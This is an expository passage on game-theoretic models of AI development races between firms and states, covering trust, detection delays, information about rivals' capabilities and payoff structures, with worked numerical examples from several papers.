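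In the formula for the value of waiting, the cost fades at the rate ω + r + λ − α and the benefit at r + λ − α + β. When ω is at least β, the cost fades at least as fast as the benefit. So a long wait may be better even if a short one is a bad idea, but a wait of intermediate length is never the best plan. The firm should either stop today or wait until it hears, however long that takes. Comparing these two options defines ℓ_J, and stopping today is optimal if ℓ is at least ℓ_J.

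In this middle zone, stopping on any other common date is also an equilibrium, because the stationary race looks the same at every date and nobody learns anything before the planned stop. Some of these equilibria are much worse than others. If the hazard is 1 a year and the firms agree to stop together in a year's time, the chance of disaster before then is 63%.

Endless racing also remains an equilibrium as long as ℓ is no higher than ℓ_F. If neither firm plans to stop until it hears that the other has stopped, the odds stay at ℓ, so stopping first is the same gamble at every date. At p = 13%, that gamble is worth 1.07 and racing forever is worth 1.18, so a firm never gains by stopping first.

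In the middle zone, which runs from p = 8.7% to p = 17.4% in the example, the outcome depends on what rational firms expect of each other. Both stop if each expects the other to stop on a known date, but they race until disaster if each expects the other to wait for proof. A crazy rival would bring disaster in either case.

Faster news can raise ℓ_J above ℓ_F, which eliminates the middle zone. In that case, every equilibrium below ℓ_F is a race to ruin, and the limit on endless racing described next applies above ℓ_F.

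### When stopping first pays

Above ℓ_F, a rational firm would rather stop first than race forever, so there is no equilibrium in which nobody ever stops. If such a firm expected its rival to stop only after seeing proof that the firm was rational, it would provide that proof by stopping first.

This doesn't guarantee that somebody stops, because the firms may still end up in a war of attrition. If one firm holds out long enough, its rival becomes more convinced that the firm is crazy. Two rational firms could each mistake the other's persistence for craziness and never stop.

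Fudenberg and Koh proved that if both firms are rational, the chance that both race forever is at most (ℓ_F/ℓ)². Let s_A be the chance that a rational A never stops unless it hears that B has stopped, and let s_B be the same for B. Both race forever only if neither stops first, which has probability s_A × s_B.

Suppose s_A is larger than ℓ_F/ℓ. However long the silence lasts, the odds that A is rational and still racing, rather than crazy, never fall below ℓ × s_A, which is above ℓ_F. At those odds, B would rather stop first than race forever. B might still delay in the hope that A is about to stop. But over time, the chance that A will stop later shrinks towards zero, and so does the chance that A has already stopped without B hearing of it. Eventually B has nothing left to wait for, so a rational B always stops. That makes s_B zero, and the chance of endless racing is therefore zero. The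 same argument applies with A and B swapped. Otherwise, s_A and s_B are both at most ℓ_F/ℓ, so their product is at most (ℓ_F/ℓ)².

In the example, the limit on the chance that two rational firms never stop depends on trust as follows.

| Chance that the rival is rational | Trust, ℓ | Highest possible chance of endless racing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 71% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 24% |
| 50% | 1 | 4.4% |
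| 80% | 4 | 0.3% |

The guarantee is weak just above the threshold but soon becomes strong. At even odds, each firm has at most a 21% chance of holding out forever, unless the other is sure to give in. The square arises because the race goes on only if both firms hold out.

These percentages are limits on the chance that the firms never stop. The chance of disaster can be higher, because disaster may come before either firm gives in. If the firms took six months to stop, a hazard of 1 a year would give a 39% chance of disaster in that time. The best equilibrium also avoids this risk, because when ℓ_J is below ℓ_F, as it is here, two rational firms can still stop together on the first day and face no further danger.

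### Possible ruin and certain ruin

Slow news alone makes ruin possible but never certain, because firms that trust each other completely always have another equilibrium in which both stop. If they race, it is because each expects the other to, and a credible announcement that both will stop on Monday could be enough to change those expectations.

In the low-trust zone the same announcement fails. A firm could believe it as a statement about what rational firms will do and still race on Monday, because it thinks its rival probably isn't rational. There is no better equilibrium for the firms to move to. Slow news doesn't explain the racing in the example either. With an average delay of two years, endless racing isn't an equilibrium between firms that are certain of each other's rationality, but it is the only equilibrium once p falls below 8.7%.

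If the firms' doubts are accurate, however, the racing they cause adds little to the risk of disaster, because one crazy firm makes disaster certain whatever a rational rival does. When p is 8.7%, the chance that both firms are rational is only about 0.8%. Even if every rational firm stopped immediately, disaster would follow in more than 99% of cases, so doubt removes only the small remaining chance of safety.

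The result matters much more if the suspicion is mistaken. The proof of the low-trust case uses p only as a measure of what a firm believes, so it applies even when that belief is wrong. Two rational firms could each wrongly think the other has only a 5% chance of being rational. Both would then race to a disaster that either could have prevented by stopping, because the other would have stopped too if it had heard in time.

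## Does seeing a rival's moves sooner help?

Seeing a rival's moves sooner does not always help. When a firm doubts its rival's rationality, faster news of a stop gives the firm more reason to stop first, but it also reduces the loss from racing on until the rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh showed that, as news speeds up, the second effect can dominate at first and leave racing to disaster as the only equilibrium. In their example, news must then travel about four times faster before a stop becomes possible again.

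### How faster news moves the thresholds

In the earlier example, with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, two of a firm's options have the same value at any detection rate ω. Racing forever is worth 1.18 whatever ω is, because there is never a move to detect. If two rational firms stop together, each gets 10 whatever ω is, because neither needs to detect the other's move. The detection rate matters only for stopping first and for waiting to verify, and against a rational rival both become more valuable as ω rises.

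Faster detection increases the gain from stopping first, because the rival follows sooner. The first-stop threshold, ℓ_F, therefore falls as the detection rate rises, from infinity at the critical rate of 1/15 towards a limit of about 0.049.

A joint stop needs the opposite. It holds together only if a firm would lose enough by racing on for a while to check that its rival has really stopped. That loss is

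1/r − V_W(ω) = (λ − α)/(r(ω + r + λ − α)),

or 5/(ω + 0.6) in the example. If news takes two years on average, checking costs 4.5. If it takes a month, checking costs only 0.4. The loss is the denominator of the joint-stop threshold, so ℓ_J rises in a straight line, as 0.087(ω + 0.6), and has no upper limit. The cheaper it is to check, the surer a firm must be of its rival before it will stop without checking.

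The line is flat at ℓ_J = 0.074 when ω is below β, which here means that news takes more than four years to arrive on average. In that range, the most tempting alternative to a joint stop is to stop a moment later, and the gain from doing so doesn't depend on how fast news travels.

### One pair of suspicious rivals

Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms with trust ℓ = 0.09, so each thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. Averaged over the rival's two types, a joint stop is worth 1.51 to a rational firm. The table compares this with the two options that depend on the delay.

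| Average delay | Wait and verify, if a rational rival stops today | Stop first, if a rational rival follows | What two rational firms may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.42 | 0.86 | Stop together or race forever |
| 2.5 years | 1.49 | 0.92 | Stop together or race forever |
| 2 years | 1.53 | 0.95 | Only race forever |
| 1 year | 1.65 | 1.07 | Only race forever |
| 6 months | 1.75 | 1.20 | One stops first, perhaps after a war of attrition |
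| 1 month | 1.87 | 1.43 | One stops first, perhaps after a war of attrition |

The firms can stop together in equilibrium as long as waiting is worth no more than 1.51. This condition fails once ω rises above about 0.43, which corresponds to an average delay of 2.3 years. A firm will stop first only if doing so is worth more than the 1.18 it gets from racing forever, which requires ω above about 1.79, or an average delay of under seven months. Between these two values of ω, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. If the firms would have stopped together at a delay of 2.5 years, cutting the delay to one year lowers each rational firm's expected value by more than a fifth.

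The stop that returns at high speed is also worse than the one that disappeared, because the danger continues until the second firm hears that the first has stopped. With a hazard of 1 a year, the chance of disaster before the news arrives is one in three if news takes six months on average, and about 8% if it takes a month.

Seeing a rival's moves sooner doesn't guarantee that either side will stop. At ℓ = 0.09, the chance that both hold out forever is at most (ℓ_F/ℓ)², which is 90% if news of a rival's moves takes six months to arrive, 38% if it takes one month, and 30% if it arrives instantly.

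The harm from faster news depends on what the firms would have done without it. When news is slow, there are two equilibria, and in one of them the firms race endlessly. Faster news removes the other equilibrium, which makes no difference if the firms would have raced endlessly anyway.

### How much trust makes speed harmful?

The two thresholds cross at ℓ ≈ 0.132 and ω ≈ 0.914, which correspond to a probability of about 12% and a delay of 13 months. We can use this crossing point and the two limits to work out the effect of faster news at each level of trust.

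- **Below 4.7%** (ℓ below 0.049), rational firms race to ruin at every detection speed. Even if a rational rival followed instantly, a firm would meet one too rarely to make up for stopping in vain. This is the same level at which a binding promise between rational firms stops being worth making.
- **From 4.7% to 6.9%**, a joint stop is never possible, so faster news can only help. Once it is fast enough, a firm will stop first.
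- **From 6.9% to 11.7%**, faster news first removes the joint stop and later makes stopping first worthwhile, as in the case above.
- **Above 11.7%**, stopping first becomes worthwhile while the joint stop is still possible. Faster news never leaves the firms with racing as their only equilibrium.

Even in the last group, fast enough news rules out the joint stop. At a probability of 50%, this happens when the average delay drops below about 34 days. One firm then has to stop first, but its rival hears so soon that the chance of disaster in the meantime is only about 8%. At a probability of 80%, the joint stop disappears at a delay of eight days, and the chance of disaster is about 2%. So losing the joint stop matters less the more the firms trust each other.

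The harmful range depends heavily on the payoffs. With the payoffs just considered, it looks narrow and of little practical importance, since two firms with so little trust are rarely both rational if their doubts are accurate. In the earlier variant with λ = 0.51 and β = 0.01, the hazard barely exceeds the gain from progress, so a firm gains little by stopping a moment sooner and loses a lot by stopping in vain. The same formulas then put the harmful range between about 89% and more than 99%.

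Two firms that are each 95% sure the other is rational can stop together if news of a rival's moves takes more than 5.8 years on average, and one of them will stop first if it takes less than 3.6 months. Between those delays, racing is their only equilibrium. If their beliefs are accurate, both are rational about 90% of the time, yet they still race to disaster. Faster news could therefore do a great deal of harm to firms that trust each other well, if it shortens a delay of more than 5.8 years to one in this range.

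### Trust and observability together

Fudenberg and Koh summarize the stationary case in a four-cell table, divided by whether a rival might be crazy and whether firms see immediately when a rival stops.

| | Firms see a stop at once | Firms see a stop after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| No crazy types | Both firms stop at the ceiling in every equilibrium. | Below the critical detection rate, a joint stop and endless racing are both equilibria. Above it, every equilibrium ends in a stop, with an expected overshoot of order 1/ω when news is fast. |
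| Possible crazy types | There is one threshold, the limit of ℓ_F. Below it, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. Above it, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most the square of the limit divided by ℓ. It is zero only when one firm leads and the other follows. | There are two thresholds. Below ℓ_J, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. Between ℓ_J and ℓ_F, a joint stop and endless racing are both equilibria. Above ℓ_F, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most (ℓ_F/ℓ)². |

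The cell at the bottom right describes the case where ℓ_J is below ℓ_F.

In the top row of the table, making stops visible at once removes every bad equilibrium. In the bottom row, it also removes the joint stop. A firm that would see its rival's stop immediately loses almost nothing by waiting an instant before it stops, and the wait lets it avoid stopping in vain beside a crazy rival. Any doubt makes this worthwhile, so even two firms that are 99% sure of each other's rationality can't stop at the same moment in equilibrium. Losing the joint stop hardly matters at such high trust, because one firm can stop first and the other follows at once. In the main example, the upper bound on the chance of endless racing is then well below one in a million.

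### Seeing how capable a rival is

In the July version of their paper, Fudenberg and Koh called the detection rate "transparency". The word usually also covers other information, such as how advanced a rival's technology is. A firm might learn this without learning anything about whether the rival intends to stop. Earlier theory dealt mainly with this kind of information.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between AI developers who each choose once how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, the developer with the best performance is certain to win. If the developers strongly mind losing to each other, the race is more dangerous when they all know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

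*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised this model by adding luck. Two states compete for a powerful military technology. Each has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance, which is x − s. The winner uses the technology, and this causes a disaster for both states with probability 1 − s.

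A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. The number η measures enmity, or how much a state minds losing. A further number, m, measures how decisive a lead is. With performances k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

At m = 0, each side is equally likely to win. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model gives the same results as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's.

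That limit shows why public information may be dangerous. A state that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), up to the maximum of 1. More capable states choose more safety because they are more likely to be ahead. When capabilities are public, the leader chooses Δ/η, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead. This is the most safety it can keep without giving the other state a reason to overtake it by taking bigger risks. If the two are nearly level, the leader chooses almost no safety.

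Averaging over all pairs of capabilities gives the chance of disaster. For μ = 2, it works out as follows.

| Enmity | Each state knows only its own capability | Capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| High (η = 1) | 33% | 42% |
| Low (η = 0.2) | 12% | 10% |

Public information is worse than private information when enmity is high and slightly better when it is low. The range of capabilities also matters. At η = 0.2, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once μ is above about 2.5. The danger comes from states with similar capabilities when information is public, and from winners with low capability when it is private. In this limit, a state with low capability can win only if its rival's capability is also low. As the range widens, two states become less likely to have similar capabilities, and even less likely to both have low capability.

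All of this assumes that a small lead settles the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that as luck becomes more important, public information becomes the safer option. In the example they plot, the ranking changes at about m = 6. Two states that know they are level have the most to gain from a little more performance, so they also relax the most when performance counts for less. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same work, states in its abstract that the result of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman holds only when races are highly decisive.

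Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered states that don't even know their own capability. A race between such states is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own capability. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to risk cutting corners on safety. In all three cases, the danger is greater if the loser's safety choices matter as well as the winner's, because each state then suffers less of the harm from its own carelessness.

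The paper illustrates the model with two historical cases. The US gave little priority to speed in its satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. That launch revealed a close race, and the US launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off such a race. These cases show the mechanism at work, but they don't test it, because there are only two and it is easy to pick cases that fit after the fact.

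### Hiding a model before its release

Alternatively, a firm may see its rival's progress, but only after a delay. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so their public products lag behind their newest models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examined how this lag affects firms that are trying to hold back.

In this model, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 to 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is danger only while the frontier is ahead of safety, and it can continue even if both firms pause, until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh call it "pacing" when both firms advance at speed g, level with safety. Two pacing firms keep improving their products forever with no risk of disaster.

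Profit again rises at rate α with a firm's own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Suppose for simplicity that a constant hazard λ applies whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. The outcomes firms can sustain then depend on how λ compares with two numbers.

The lower number, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra growth in each firm's profit if both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this, both firms are better off racing, and no equilibrium keeps them at the pace of safety. The higher number, (1 − g)α, is the extra growth a firm gets by racing if its rival's path stays the same. If the hazard is between the two numbers, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but each would race if its rival wouldn't react. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms can escape it only because each can threaten to race if the other does.

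A lag in seeing a rival's moves weakens the threat. Suppose a new model stays hidden for a fixed time L before its release, and both profit and danger depend on released models. A firm that secretly speeds up can do so for a time L before its rival finds out. By then it is ahead by (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead when both race at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh proved that in this middle range, pacing is no longer an equilibrium once the lag exceeds a threshold L*.

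We can calculate L* with numbers that they use elsewhere in the paper, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, for which the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Let the constant hazard be 0.9. Per unit of initial profit, pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.4. A firm that raced and was found out immediately would get 1/2.9, or 0.345, so it wouldn't try. A firm that raced and was never found out would get 1/2.4, or 0.417. For a lag of L, the value of racing lies between these two:

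1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L).

This reaches 0.4 at L ≈ 0.61. If time is in years, the firms can hold each other to the pace of safety as long as neither can hide a model for more than about seven months. At a lower hazard of 0.6, cheating is less dangerous for the cheater, and the longest lag at which pacing holds is only about a month. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because a firm has no reason to race ahead of a rival that keeps to the pace.

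In this model, earlier disclosure never makes pacing harder to sustain, and in the middle range it can make pacing sustainable when it otherwise wouldn't be. But it doesn't guarantee restraint, because for every positive lag there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race.

### Why the answers differ

Faster news about a rival's moves can hurt in *Racing to Ruin* but only helps in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because firms wait for news differently in the two models. In the first, a doubtful firm keeps racing until it hears that its rival has stopped, which prolongs the danger. Faster news makes this kind of waiting more attractive, so it can lead to more racing. In the second, a firm that is pacing can watch its rival without speeding up. It needs to react only if it sees a breach, and the sooner it would see one, the less its rival gains from committing it.

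The firms also start from different positions in the two models. In the first, they are already racing and have to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again to punish a rival that carried on. In the second, they are already pacing, so they only have to continue, and each can retaliate. The second model leaves out the suspicion that a rival is crazy, so we can't infer from it that earlier disclosure would help firms that suspect this of each other.

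In the work on capabilities, each side learns how close the race is and then makes a single choice, so nobody can use the information to reward restraint or punish a breach. The information's effect depends on how large the gap turns out to be and how much a small lead matters.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm most needs to know its rival's type, which none of these changes in visibility would reveal. If both firms could see each other's type, two rational firms would be in the top row of the four-way table, where they can stop together at any detection speed. A rational firm with a crazy rival would know not to stop in vain. At ℓ = 0.09, knowing the rival's type would raise a rational firm's expected value to 1.91, compared with 1.51 when rational firms stop despite their doubts.

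Information about capabilities doesn't help here, because a rational firm and a crazy one advance at the same speed until one of them stops. A firm that waits to verify is trying to learn whether its rival is rational, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. With instant detection, a firm that waits while a rational rival stops gets the full payoff of 1.91. But waiting reveals whether the rival is rational only if a rational rival would stop without waiting itself.

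## Would rivals race even if they trusted each other?

Rivals who trusted each other would still race if racing benefited them even against a rival that had already stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a stage like this before the ceiling, while the profit from progress still outweighs the danger. Several other works explain the AI race by its payoffs alone, without any doubts about rationality. If these works are right, convincing rivals of each other's rationality would not slow the race.

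### A prize for coming first

The simplest of these explanations comes from *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the think tank RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In its model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks. Each country chooses once between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country will develop AGI first, whatever they choose.

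The country that develops the technology first receives A, and the other receives B. If both move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and lowers it by c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain before subtracting c is 2.4. The country's expected payoffs then depend on c as follows.

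| Shared cost | Both cautious | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Cautious alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7.4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| c = 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 2 | −0.4 |

If its rival accelerates, a country suffers the catastrophe whatever it does, and it gains 2.4 by accelerating too. The size of the catastrophe, c, therefore affects its choice only if the rival is cautious. At c = 1, a country would race even if it trusted its rival to be cautious, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. But at c = 4 it would race only if it doubted its rival's caution, which makes the game an assurance game and is the only case the report's title describes.

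Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the countries may hold back if they have time to respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Suppose c = 1, the countries' pace doesn't affect what they earn before AGI arrives, and both accelerate for good once either has done so. Staying cautious is worth 6. A country that accelerates first expects 7.4 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it doesn't. Accelerating first is therefore better only if AGI has more than about a 42% chance of arriving before the rival can react.

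### When the disaster cancels out

A bolder argument is that the size of a shared disaster can't deter anyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who can each deploy AGI at a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V to whoever deployed it. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

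- **Deploying first:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Coming second:** −(1 − π)D

The same disaster term appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I. At π = 0.8 and I = 1, going first is better for any V above 1.25, however large D is.

But deploying yields an expected profit only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. For D = 100, V must be above 26.25. Tan calls the values of V between 1.25 and 26.25 the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Raising D to 1,000 moves the top of the region to about 251 but doesn't change the bottom.

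The algebra is correct, but it leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. At V = 10, deploying first is worth −13 and coming second is worth −20, but both players get 0 if neither deploys. A player who expects the other to hold back should therefore hold back too, so adding this option turns the suicide region into an assurance game.

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same point. Tan gives waiting a payoff of 0 in that case, because the threat of retaliation keeps the peace, and the disaster term no longer cancels. The resulting threshold for a first strike has the same formula as the top of the suicide region when the winner takes everything. The two cases differ because Tan makes different assumptions about what the rival will do if a player waits.

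Tan leaves out joint restraint on the grounds that the race is already under way, so each player should take the other's acceleration as given. This assumes what needs explaining. The older theory of preemption, on which Tan builds, offers a better defence. Suppose both players know that V will rise steadily to 30 while π stays at 0.8. At 30, going first is worth 3 and coming second −20, so both will rush to deploy. With an even chance of going first, each can expect −8.5 on average. A player would do better to deploy earlier, at V = 25, for a payoff of −1. Its rival can foresee this and deploy at 20, for −5. The same reasoning brings deployment forward until V is about 1.25, where going first is no better than coming second. Two players who are certain of each other's rationality can still deploy this early, because each knows that the other's restraint won't last.

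### Why the benchmark gives a different answer

Fudenberg and Koh proved that rational firms stop at the ceiling in the benchmark without crazy types, even though disaster strikes both firms equally there too. In their model, the shared danger cancels out of a firm's decision only when its rival never stops. In the stationary case, racing on against such a rival is worth more than stopping, however high the hazard.

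The hazard affects a player's choice only if stopping could lead the rival to stop too, which would end the danger. Tan's calculation is therefore right for a player who is certain that its rival is crazy, but a player who thinks its rival might also stop has to include the disaster that stopping could prevent.

Two features of the benchmark keep restraint from breaking down. First, a rival can see a stop and respond while there is still time, whereas in Tan's model the first deployment ends the game. Second, once the firms are past the ceiling, it never again becomes profitable to keep racing against a rival that has stopped, so neither firm needs to move early to avoid a later rush.

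Rivals that trusted each other could still race if there were a finish line. In the stationary example, a joint stop is worth 10 and the hazard is 1 a year. Suppose the technology becomes safe at some point, and the first firm to reach that point wins a prize worth 100. A firm whose rival had stopped would then keep racing if the finish were less than about 2.2 years away, accepting up to an 89% chance of disaster on the way. Near the finish, the assurance game would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh's result therefore depends on no prize being close enough and large enough to make a firm race after its rival has stopped.

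Tan also considers players who each believe their own AGI would be safer than their rival's. This belief adds D times the difference in safety to the value of going first. If a player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 75%, then at D = 100 the extra value is 5. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the player would rather deploy first than come second even if AGI were worth nothing. In this case, a larger disaster makes the player hurry more. Two players can distrust each other's competence in this way while fully trusting each other's rationality. But this distrust justifies deploying only if the rival would otherwise deploy.

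### How the number of firms matters

The models so far have two players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a market of firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend more of them on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

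As a simplified example, suppose a race has a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe in which every firm loses 60, and one firm's departure wouldn't change that chance. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 100. With n firms equally likely to win, each has an expected payoff of 70/n − 18.

| Number of firms | Expected payoff from racing | Payoff from leaving while the others race |
|---|---|---|
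| 2 | 17 | −18 |
| 3 | 5.3 | −18 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −18 |
| 10 | −11 | −18 |

With four or more firms, all would be better off if nobody raced, but a firm that dropped out alone would still suffer the catastrophe. As Dziuda said in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Trust would not help the firms in this example. If all the others stopped, the remaining firm could race alone for an expected payoff of 52. Knowing that firms race at an expected loss is therefore not enough to tell whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as here, or in an assurance game, as in Tan's suicide region.

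In the full model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety.

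### When self-interest favours a pause

Payoffs can also favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or pause to make it as safe as possible. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both states. In the harshest version, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.

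For two equally capable states, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper plots, their formulas give three outcomes:

- **C below 1.6:** each state races whatever the other does.
- **C between 1.6 and 8.9:** each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **C above 8.9:** each state pauses even if the other races.

If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. So when a state has less to fear from losing, a smaller catastrophe is enough to make a pause worthwhile.

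Unequal states can reach a fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". For example, if the stronger state would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and C is 2, it pauses whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway. The weaker state races because it needs the extra speed. Trust cannot produce a joint pause here, because the weaker state would take advantage of it.

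A state in this model may pause even while its rival races, because a "pause" is not a complete stop. The pausing state still has an 18% chance of beating an equally capable racing rival, and if it wins, it prevents the catastrophe. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm that stops alone does not prevent the catastrophe.

In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader can benefit from slowing down even if its rival never does. The leader can slow to the pace of safety research and avoid all danger until the follower catches up. If the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α, the leader gains by doing this for a while against such a rival, so endless racing by both is not an equilibrium.

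Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly recognise the danger. They cite opinion polls, statements by experts, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't measure how bad governments think a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race, and their model depends on that comparison.

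### How payoffs and doubt combine

An August 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, makes the comparison with a simpler model. Building superintelligence brings doom with probability q, in which case both sides lose D. Otherwise the winner gains W. If neither side builds it, both get 0.

A side that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, where q is the risk of doom, W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. This is positive only if q is below W/(W + D), which is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt, or assurance game, above it. The threshold is above 50% only if W is greater than D, so only in that case does the model support some people's argument that an agreement could work only if the risk of doom were well above 50%.

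As the essay points out, the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody can lose to a rival that isn't building. But the harm from losing, L, does affect how much trust a side needs to pause above the crossover. Suppose each side has an equal chance of winning if both build. The expected gain from pausing is qD − (1 − q)W if the rival pauses too, and the expected loss is (1 − q)(W + L)/2 if the rival builds. As in the earlier one-shot game, the odds that the rival will pause must be at least the loss divided by the gain.

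For W = 1 and D = 9, the rival must be at least this likely to pause.

| Chance of doom | If losing is as bad as winning is good | If losing is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No probability is high enough | No probability is high enough |
| 11% | 90% | 95% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% |

At a 5% risk, each side would race even if it were certain that the other would pause. Just above the crossover, even a small doubt that its rival will pause is enough to keep a side racing. At a 50% risk, a side will pause unless it strongly doubts that its rival will. A race can therefore begin because both sides prefer to race, and continue because they doubt each other once the risk has grown.

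Fear of losing also makes doubt more harmful. At a 20% risk of disaster, a side that thinks its rival is 50% likely to pause should pause if losing is as bad as winning is good, but race if losing is three times as bad.

### What separates the models

The two-player models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves and how the race ends.

| Model | When does racing pay against a rival that holds back? | Can one side reduce the danger alone? | Can somebody win safely? |
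|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | When the gain from being first exceeds the shared cost | No | Yes |
| Tan | When deploying yields an expected profit | No | Yes |
| Roussel and colleagues | When catastrophe is not too costly compared with winning | Yes | Yes |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | When the chance of doom is below the crossover | No | Yes |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Before the ceiling | No | Only if both firms stop |

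The factor in the last column also affects how bad racing is. In the first four models, a race ends with a winner and some chance of catastrophe. In *Racing to Ruin*, endless racing has no winner. Doubt does the most damage in a race with no safe finish, which is also where a firm has the least reason to continue if its rival has stopped.

### A test

To tell these explanations apart, we would need to see what a side does when it has proof that its rival has stopped and can't quickly start again. If it keeps racing, then racing is its best choice whatever the rival does, and more trust wouldn't change its behavior. If it stops, this is an assurance game, and it had been racing because of what it expected the rival to do.

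A side may expect its rival to race either because it doubts that the rival is rational or because it thinks a rational rival will race, since that rival expects everyone else to. A public agreement to stop on a known date could remove only the second worry.

Raising trust only a little is a weaker test of whether rivals would race anyway. If the risk of doom is 20% and losing is as bad as winning is good, a side will pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. It would keep racing if its estimate rose from 10% to 35%, as would a side for which racing is best whatever its rival does, but it would stop if the estimate rose to 50%. At a 5% risk, it would race even if it were certain its rival would pause.

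## When do doubts about an opponent cause conflict, and when restraint?

Doubts about an opponent cause restraint when the best reply to someone who never gives way is to give way, as in chicken, and conflict when the best reply is to fight on, as in the assurance game. The classic models of irrational opponents, from the early 1980s, mostly resemble chicken. A tiny chance that a rival is irrational can make everyone else back off, so rational players gain by seeming irrational. Fudenberg and Koh took their crazy type from this literature, but in their race the chance of facing one leads to conflict instead.

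### A chain store that might enjoy a fight

The game theorist Reinhard Selten devised a game about a monopolist with shops in many towns. In each town in turn, a new competitor decides whether to enter the market. If it enters, the monopolist either shares the market or fights a price war. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) uses the following payoffs, where a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1.

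| | Competitor | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | a |
| Competitor enters, monopolist shares | b | 0 |
| Competitor enters, monopolist fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Selten used backward induction to show that the monopolist never fights, even though fighting the first few competitors might seem likely to frighten off the rest. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the monopolist shares the market. The last competitor therefore enters whatever happened earlier, which makes a fight in the second-to-last town pointless too. The same reasoning works back to the first town, so every competitor enters.

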